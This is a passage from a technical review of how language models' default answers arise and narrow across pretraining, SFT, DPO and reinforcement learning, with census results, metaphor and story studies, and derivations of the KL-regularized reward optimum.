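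### Counts of co-occurrence in open training data

For facts, co-occurrence predicts a model's behaviour better than separate word counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how well a simple linear function can reproduce relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, inside OLMo models. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names occur together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the first name alone and 0.59 for the second. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also finds that a fact's frequency in OLMo's data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. But each of these questions has one right answer, so the results don't show how a model chooses among many right answers.

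The evidence is weaker for general knowledge about categories. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) calculated the PMI of 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow, in the open training data of the Pythia and OLMo 3 models. They then tested whether each model adjusted the feature's probability to the context. For instance, "fast" should be less probable after "airplanes with broken engines" than after "red airplanes".

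PMI had almost no relation to these scores in small models. The correlation was statistically significant in only one of the twelve models, Pythia-12B, where it was 0.13 and accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The pair "blueberries" and "rich in antioxidants" had one of the lowest scores despite a PMI far above the median.

This isn't strong evidence against category-conditional frequency, because Mun and colleagues measured how flexibly a model applies a feature rather than how readily it produces one. In a controlled experiment, they trained small models from scratch on children's stories, with added text about invented groups such as the fast "pezzdens". When the added text only repeated the feature, the model preserved the plain association well, but a context that should have strengthened it raised the feature's probability in only 3% of tests. Plain repetition might therefore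 help create a default while making it less responsive to context.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that raw frequency matters more than co-occurrence. Li, Goel and colleagues had the base model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from one of 110 cultures probably eats or wears, and collected 300 completions per culture for each topic. They counted an item as generic if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures. Generic items, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. The model tended to produce a generic item for more cultures if the item appeared more often in the training data, with rank correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing.

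Li and colleagues searched the training data for items with a distinctive link to a culture. For each item and culture, they calculated the share of documents mentioning the item that also mention the culture and are largely about it. If one culture's share stood out clearly from the others, they classed the item as memorised for that culture. On average, memorised items made up only 4.1% of the food responses and 0.8% of the clothing responses, but they made up 42% of the responses for Mexican food.

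The method identifies exclusive links, as the last column of the vegetable table does. Miso soup can qualify for Japan because many documents that mention it are about Japan. Rice can't easily qualify for any culture, even if it appears near the word "Japanese" far more often than miso soup does. The model might therefore be following category-conditional frequency when it answers "rice". Rice is also a sensible guess about a neighbour's dinner in much of the world, so the answer may not reflect a bias towards common words.

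Apparently, no one has published a study that counts how often words occur as examples of their categories and compares those counts with models' default examples. OLMo 3's open training data would make such a study possible. An investigator could count Hearst patterns for each of the 96 census categories and check whether the model's default matches the most frequent example more often than it matches the most frequent word overall. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* warns that many valid pairs never occur in such phrases, so the search would also need to cover other places where people give examples, such as quizzes, word lists and children's books.

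The test should compare the counts with the base model's answers as well as the assistant's. If "carrot" leads in both the pretraining text and the base model's answers, post-training may only have strengthened an existing lead. If it leads in neither, post-training is the more likely cause.

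## Finding the training stage at which a default appears

The step from the base model to the first tuned checkpoint is the hardest to interpret when comparing checkpoints to find when an answer such as "oak" becomes the most common. A base model may continue "Name a tree" with another instruction, such as "Name a flower", instead of answering. It will then rarely produce "oak", even if that is the tree it would have given as an example.

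### The census prompts at each stage

Parikh ran each of the 96 census prompts 20 times on checkpoints from four open pipelines and scored the replies against those of the 105 models in the census. Three of the pipelines include checkpoints from between training stages. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the census's most common answer, with its average surprisal in parentheses.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
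|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% (5.88 bits) | 54% (2.44) | 58% (2.18) | 57% (2.15) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% (5.82) | 37% (3.74) | 43% (3.36) | 42% (3.26) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% (8.69) | 22% (5.62) | 19% (5.75) | 18% (5.92) |

SFT brings the largest change in each pipeline. It accounts for 31 of the 34 points that OLMo 3.1 32B gains during post-training. The 32B model's answers also become less varied with SFT, as their average entropy falls from 3.19 bits to 1.35. Later stages lower it only to 1.09. Tülu 3 moves slightly away from the census answers after SFT. Parikh had only the base and final models for the fourth pipeline, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, where the share rose from 15% to 40%.

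These scores are comparable only when they come from the same pipeline. Parikh ran the checkpoints locally, some in compressed 8-bit form. The final Nemotron model scored 3.57 bits when run locally but 1.90 through a commercial service, and its most common answer differed between the two setups in 38 of the 96 categories.

The base models also continued raw text, while the tuned models received a chat request, so part of the rise at SFT comes from learning to answer. To separate this from a change in preference, Parikh compared the probabilities each model assigned to the census's most common answers, about six per category, instead of comparing replies. For the base models, Parikh wrote the request as a plain question followed by a space for the answer.

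The base models ranked the most common answer in the census first among these candidates in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the most common answer's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%. In most categories, then, the base model already gave the later default a higher probability than the other main candidates, and SFT taught the model to answer and widened that gap.

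A model that merely favoured common words would probably also beat 17%, though. The candidates come from the census, so the list may not include a base model's own favourite. The two totals of 68% may also cover different categories, since a default could have appeared in one category while a default in another disappeared.

### The seed distribution

A base model's distribution of answers to a request depends heavily on the wording. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) had a base model name a random digit and found a peak at 7 with one wording and a strong preference for 1 with another. They propose that SFT makes the model settle on one of these existing distributions, whatever the wording. They call it the seed distribution, after the seed crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

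They tested this on OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, each at four checkpoints, using 15 random choices such as a die roll, a digit, a prime under 50 and an integer from 1 to 500. For each task they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". They discarded replies without a valid number and sampled until each opening had produced 2,000 valid answers. This reduces the problem of base models that don't answer, as does using openings that a number naturally follows.

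The distance between two distributions $x$ and $y$ over $n$ possible answers is their mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

If $X_{\text{base}}$ and $X_{\text{SFT}}$ are the sets of distributions that the openings produce before and after SFT, the seed is the base distribution with the smallest average distance from those after SFT:

$$x_{\text{seed}} = \arg\min_{x \in X_{\text{base}}} \frac{1}{|X_{\text{SFT}}|}\sum_{y \in X_{\text{SFT}}} \text{MSE}(x,y)$$

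Samanta and colleagues then compare the seed's distance from the furthest SFT distribution with its distance from the furthest base distribution:

$$r = \frac{\max_{y \in X_{\text{SFT}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},y)}{\max_{x \in X_{\text{base}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x)}$$

Suppose, as an invented case, that a model chooses among 1, 2 and 3, and that the researchers try three openings.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | Distance from C |
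|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, opening A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.292 |
| Base, opening B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Base, opening C | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After SFT, every opening | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

C is the seed, and the ratio is 0.007/0.292, or about 0.02. For the later stages, the researchers select the seed's most probable answers until they account for at least 90% of its probability, then add up the probabilities a later model assigns to those answers. Here the answers are 2 and 3, and their total is 0.95 after SFT. If DPO changed the model's probabilities to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, the total would rise to 0.99 even though the distribution had moved away from the seed's.

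The results followed this pattern on average. The distance ratio fell sharply at SFT in both model families. After SFT, the distance from the seed rose slightly, while the probability on the seed's main answers reached about 1.43 times its base level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

The evidence that SFT selects an existing distribution is weaker than it looks, because Samanta and colleagues chose the seed by comparing the base distributions with the SFT result. With 100 varied candidates and only six faces on a die, one candidate may well match that result closely by chance. Choosing the seed before SFT would be a better test, but they leave that to future work. They also found that a distribution from one family's base model could serve as the seed for the other family, but they chose that seed, too, by its closeness to the other family's SFT distributions.

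The account also fails, or can't be tested, when there are many possible answers. For integers from 1 to 500, the probability on the seed's main answers fell instead of rising, although the distance ratio still dropped. The researchers suspect the measures are unreliable here, since 2,000 samples spread over 500 numbers leave only about four for each. For random colours and one-word metaphors about time, their 100 openings didn't reveal a seed, so they used the average SFT distribution instead and found that later stages concentrated probability on its main answers. That supports the claim about later stages but doesn't show whether the base model already had the distribution. A request for a tree is closer to these open-ended tasks than to a die roll.

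### Metaphors with and without examples

Another way to test where a default comes from is to control the SFT data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) did this with metaphors in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. The default here is the metaphor's vehicle, the thing it compares its topic to. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". These metaphors excluded the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any vehicle that might bias the result.

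The tuned model still had a preferred vehicle for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. Training on a different format, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", produced similar vehicles, but the choices were less concentrated. The river can't have come from the added metaphors, so the preference very probably dates from pretraining.

In separate runs, the researchers then added one metaphor for each of the five topics. The share of the metaphor's vehicle rose to between 48% and 92% if that vehicle was already the most common, but stayed between 1% and 12% if it was the sixth most common. Adding food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, did not work.

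These runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and this might have limited what the model could learn. Fortier and colleagues therefore repeated the main conditions with full fine-tuning.

| Topic and top vehicle | Format only | One example with the top vehicle | One example with a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
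| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model again never used the food vehicles, but the top vehicle's share fell for every topic in the food condition. The largest drop was for nostalgia, where photograph's share fell by 47 points. A single odd example may therefore weaken a default without replacing it, although some of the fall could be ordinary variation between training runs.

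### Base models with an assistant's opening words

If the preferences date from pretraining, a suitable prompt should bring them out in a base model. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let them continue. The vehicles for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the same text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", the answers converged. The table shows the top vehicle with this opening, next to Llama 3.1's top vehicle after the LoRA run that taught only the format.

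| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | OLMo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% | River |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% | Photograph |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% | Shadow |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% | Map |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% | Compass |

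In a related experiment in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), a small tuned model supplied the next word wherever a large base model was unsure of it. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the results suggest that an assistant-like opening leads a base model into a narrower range of continuations.

Strong defaults can thus exist without post-training, though they may still depend on text from assistants in earlier training data. The Olmo 3 team put instruction data into midtraining, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was trained on similar material. The default also changes with the prompt. After three familiar metaphors (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), river made up 82% of the vehicles for time. After three less conventional ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), it made up 27%, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other vehicles.

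### Revealing a default or introducing one

In one experiment by Fortier and colleagues, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in the SFT training set were enough for the model to adopt it. This contradicts their conclusion that SFT can't introduce convergence, only reveal and amplify it.

The researchers regard even one copy as a strong test, because models converge on many prompts that never occur in the tuning data. That is fair for those prompts, but for prompts that do occur, even seven copies are a weak test. Seven copies make up less than 1% of this small dataset, and a commercial dataset with millions of examples could easily contain a popular answer more than seven times. However, the researchers used checkpoints from the fourteenth pass through the data, so the model had processed the seven copies about 98 times in total. Nobody has shown whether the number of copies or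 their share of the dataset matters more.

"Serendipity" is a harder case for the claim. Parikh asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B 200 times to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 usable replies. After SFT it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 replies (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

The base model may have given the word some small probability from the start, since zero out of 199 is compatible with a true probability of up to about 1.5% and the model was continuing raw text. Even so, SFT moved the word from rare or absent to first place, which is more than revealing an existing default. A later section examines where the word occurs in the training data. However, this pipeline can't fully explain the census result, because the final model seldom gives the word. The smaller OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 models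 never gave it in 50 tries at any stage.

Post-training also replaces some other defaults. In the metaphor table, Llama's top vehicle differs between the base model and the tuned one for three of the five topics, although the tuning data contained none of these metaphors. Ansari found that tuned models, unlike base models, avoid round numbers. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 census categories. Some of these differences may be noise, because v3.2's answers vary so much between runs.

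Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that different prompts or tuning data bring out different ones. This fits the evidence, but it makes the claim that tuning reveals defaults already in the base model very hard to refute. Every answer has some probability in the base model, so someone could describe any new default as latent. Researchers can test the claim only if they specify the prompt and how highly the base model must rank an answer for it to count as latent.

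Experiments on opinions show that post-training can reverse a model's preference. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to take one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. After SFT on a small part of the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. The trained side became the default even where the starting model had favored the other. DPO and reinforcement learning produced the same kind of shift.

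In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) ran a similar study starting from base models. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, and varied the share of each group's answers in the training data. On the questions covered in training, the models' preferences leaned the same way as the data, but more strongly. The researchers also tested eleven checkpoints with different party preferences, some of them extreme, and found that a second round of SFT on a suitable mix could remove the preference from each.

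Both studies trained on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to change which of the given options it chooses. This is easier than coming up with a sandwich as a metaphor for time. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Fortier and colleagues make. Very little SFT data, sometimes none on the topic, can strengthen an answer that the base model already favours, but establishing an unlikely answer takes more.

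### Why some studies place the loss later

Several studies attribute most of the loss of variety to the stages after SFT. Studies disagree partly because they use different tasks. West and Potts found that the Llama 3.1 base models already chose 7 more often than any other number, though only slightly. Of the tuned versions, the one trained with SFT alone stayed closest to an even spread. They also had the models play two games against an opponent that knew their probabilities and exploited any predictable choice. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

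| Game and model size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Full Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

The largest fall comes at DPO in rock paper scissors and at SFT in hide and seek, even though the models and training are the same. The stage that matters most therefore depends on what the investigator asks.

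The choice of measure also affects which stage appears responsible. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety in Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, to DPO. Liu drew ten replies to each of 200 factual questions and grouped replies that shared enough letter pairs. All ten replies fell into one group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after SFT and 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. But the average number of groups per question fell by almost the same amount at both steps, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01.

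A measure that registers only complete agreement tends to make the last stage look responsible for the change. If SFT reduced the typical number of groups from nine to three and DPO reduced it from three to one, the single-group rate would show the whole change at DPO. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, Liu found almost no loss of groups, with the average number falling from 9.46 to 9.02 with SFT and rising back to 9.31 by the end.

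Fortier and colleagues' evidence for an early loss has the opposite problem. They compared whole replies to 100 open-ended requests and found high average similarity already after SFT. For Tülu 3 8B, however, the average rose from 0.706 after SFT to 0.802 after DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between replies that express different ideas, so the score after SFT is weak evidence that the replies share an idea. Fortier and colleagues also left the base models out of the comparison, so we can't tell how much of the similarity SFT added.

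The training data explain another part of the disagreement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the three lines of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 replies. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

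| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines use the same methods in the same order, yet DPO removes far more variety from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues point to the SFT data as the reason. The Think examples came from two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources.

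The figure of −38 for Instruct compares the OLMo 3 7B base model with the Instruct line's SFT checkpoint, so it combines the effects of two rounds of SFT. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. The first round had reduced variety to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%.

A fall in variety also doesn't have to mean a stronger default. Some of the lost replies were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of two programming tests. Requests such as "Name a tree" have many correct answers, so a study of defaults should score replies to such requests directly.

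*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. In a pipeline with separate checkpoints for each method, SFT caused the largest drop when the models wrote stories. DPO then lowered it from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, lowered it to 2.19. The SFT result agrees with the census, but a model with few plausible next tokens can still choose a different tree from other models.

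A single sequence of checkpoints can't fully separate the effects of the training stages, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Liu and colleagues therefore compared five sequences, all starting with SFT. The imbalance in the data grew least when DPO came before reinforcement learning, and it remained strong when the order was reversed. The effect of either stage thus depends partly on the model it starts from.

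*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses cross-tuning to separate the effects of the base model and the tuning data on 32 cognitive biases. It trains two base models separately on each of two instruction datasets. An investigator could do the same with two base models that favour different vegetables. If each model kept its default whichever dataset it was trained on, pretraining would be the likelier source. If both models gave the same vegetable after training on the same dataset, the investigator would look next at the examples in that dataset.

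## Tracing a default to training examples and rewards

Once a comparison of checkpoints has identified the training stage where a default likely arose, an investigator can look for the cause in that stage's examples and rewards. The examples may contain the default more often than other valid answers, or the reward may score it more highly. Either finding shows only that the model could have learned the default there. To show that it did, someone has to repeat the training without those examples, or with a different reward, and check whether the default changes. Few studies have done this, so most published traces show only correlations.

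### Lighthouses in stories

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from OLMo 3 7B Think, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, a keeper in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

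The researchers had a small model extract the first names, settings and professions from each story to find the most common ones. They kept the words that at least half of the models used, then applied a statistical procedure to separate a core of 11 words from the rest. The core words are Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse and seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

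To check whether human writers also use these words a lot, Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data they could search. A classifier separated the fiction in OLMo 3's data from everything else.

| Text | "Elias" per million words | "Elara" per million words | "Lighthouse" per million words |
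|---|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Web text, fiction | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Web text, other | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Post-training data, fiction | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Post-training data, other | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels, and "lighthouse" about 550 times. Amateur fiction is no closer to the models' stories. Only 0.09% of 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts mention a lighthouse. The researchers chose words that were common in the models' stories, so some gap was bound to appear, but that choice alone is unlikely to produce differences this large.

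The fiction in the post-training data comes closest, at least for the names. "Elias" is about 20 times as common there as in the novels, but "lighthouse" is less than twice as common. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contain a core word. Even this figure probably overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because the core words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", which are at least as common in the novels.

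### Preference data as a suspect

Hamilton and Mimno note in their abstract that the core words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, but they conclude in the body of the paper that the words' prevalence in pretraining or post-training data can't explain the stories. Both statements could be true if training greatly amplified a few examples, but the counts don't show that it did.

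The share of stories containing the core words rises with each stage of OLMo 3's post-training, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the SFT data contains most of these stories, with 2,092, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data.

For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred response in each pair. If the rejected response also mentions a lighthouse, the pair does little to train the model to favour lighthouses. A better test is whether the word occurs more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. The reinforcement learning figure is also hard to interpret, because in that stage the model learns from responses it generates itself, so a story stored in the dataset may never have been a training target.

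If all four models had learned their stories from the same preference data, they would probably also share a favourite name. They don't.

| Word, per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

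All four models use the lighthouse, but each of the three names appears mainly in one model's writing, and Claude rarely uses any of them. A shared dataset is therefore a more plausible explanation for the setting than for the names.

OLMo 3's stories can be compared directly with its own data. Elara is the most common of the three names in the post-training fiction, followed by Elias and then Mara, and the model's stories have the same order with much larger gaps. Elara is twice as common as Elias in the data but more than seven times as common in the stories, so the model seems to amplify an existing lead. But the professions don't fit this pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training fiction, while "keeper" is more than twice as common as "mayor" in OLMo 3's stories.

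As with category-conditional frequency, the relevant number may be the share of lighthouses among stories written for open requests, rather than among all stories. When Hamilton and Mimno sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as adult content. A story about a cartoon character usually answers a request that names the character, so it teaches a model little about what to write when someone asks only for "a story". The share of stories that contain a core word also varies between sources. Most of the post-training stories come from WildChat and its derivatives, where only 2.6% contain one, compared with 20.4% of 1,650 stories in one set of prompts that test instruction-following.

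Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which leaves the more harmless stories. That could explain why the models write generic stories, but not why so many of the stories involve lighthouses instead of, say, farms.

OLMo 3 may also have learned the habit from other models. Karouzos and colleagues report that two teacher models wrote the SFT examples for its Think line. If the habit came from them, an investigator would have to explain the teachers' defaults. The investigator could first request 1,000 stories from each OLMo 3 checkpoint to find the training stage at which the lighthouses appear. Repeating that stage without the 3,053 stories would then test whether those stories are the cause.

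### "Serendipity" in the SFT data

The starting point is clearer for OLMo 3.1 32B, because Parikh already knew that the word became the model's most common answer during SFT. Parikh searched the SFT data and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or roughly one in 5,400.

Some of these examples closely resemble the request. The SFT data includes synthetic examples of a model using tools, and in some the tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A model trained on these examples could learn to associate requests for an arbitrary word with "serendipity", even though the word is rare in the dataset.

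How strongly the tool's replies could have this effect depends on which text the loss covered. If it covered only the assistant's text, the model saw the tool's replies as context but wasn't directly trained to produce them. However, the assistant may have repeated the word in its next message, which the model would have been trained to produce.

Parikh describes the trace as correlational. OLMo 3 7B never gave the word in 50 tries, so if its SFT data contained similar examples, those examples alone weren't enough to produce it. The word's frequency in the simulated tool replies also needs an explanation. If a language model wrote those replies, the 21 occurrences may reflect that model's own default. Repeating SFT without the random-word examples would show whether OLMo 3.1 32B's default depends on them.

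### The target of reward training

Examples can't explain everything, because preference training and reinforcement learning also depend on which responses score well. A standard form of this training maximises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before the stage began. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The training objective is

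$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

The distribution that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

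where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms that contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. DPO derives its loss from the same formula, although it trains on comparisons rather than explicit rewards.

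GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A program that accepts any tree would therefore not change how many times more likely oak is than larch at the optimum.

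When rewards differ, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the effect on probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A difference in reward can also replace a default. If the reference model gives oak a probability of 0.5 and larch 0.2, larch becomes as likely as oak when its reward is higher by $\beta\log 2.5$, or about $0.92\beta$, which is less than 0.001 at the same $\beta$.

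### Collapse with equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a prompt asking it to choose 1 or 2 at random. The reward was 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model gave only one of the numbers by the end, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer before training.

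Because the researchers ran the training themselves, this is causal evidence that reward training can turn a mild preference into a fixed answer. But the formula for the optimum predicts that, with equal rewards, a model that started with 70% ones and 30% twos would finish with the same split. The optimum also can't favour the number that was less likely at the start, yet some runs seem to have settled on 2.

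Chance probably contributes. If an early batch of responses happens to contain more correct 1s than 2s, training makes 1 more likely, and the next batch contains even more 1s. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a model towards one of several equally good outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. When GX-Chen and colleagues increased the reward for the less likely correct number by just enough to cancel the starting model's preference, many models gave the two numbers almost equally often.

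### A reward for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that a reward can favour the default even when all the answers are equally good. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied random numbers.) They suggest that people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. The word has a different meaning here from the typicality ratings for members of a category. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the probability a base model gives it, and write the reward as

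$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Since $\epsilon$ is the same for every answer, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Dividing the bias term by $\beta$ and applying the exponential turns it into a power:

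$$e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Multiplying this by the $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ already in the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If the answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives three trees probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, so the exponent is 3.

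| Tree | Before training | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Maple | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Larch | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Dividing each cube by their total, 0.16, gives the final column. Oak rises from half of the answers to more than three quarters, even though it is no better than the other answers. Sampling the reference model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but here the change is in the model's weights, so setting the temperature to 1 won't undo it.

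Raising the probabilities to a power above 1 never changes the order of the answers. This bias can therefore explain why carrot dominates if the reference model already prefers carrot, but not why the reference model would prefer it. In 32% to 44% of the census categories, the base models that Parikh tested ranked another candidate above the census's most common answer, so sharpening alone would not make the most common answer their default.

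The derivation also assumes that the model used to measure typicality is the reference model. In practice, the reference is usually the SFT checkpoint, and raters' sense of what is typical may be closer to the base model's. If so, the optimum for equally useful answers would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and an answer that SFT introduced could become less common. "Serendipity" became less common in OLMo 3.1 32B during DPO and reinforcement learning. That fits the modified formula, but a reward that disfavoured the word for another reason would have the same effect.

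### Evidence for typicality bias

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt, as judged by those ratings, and tested whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5's base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

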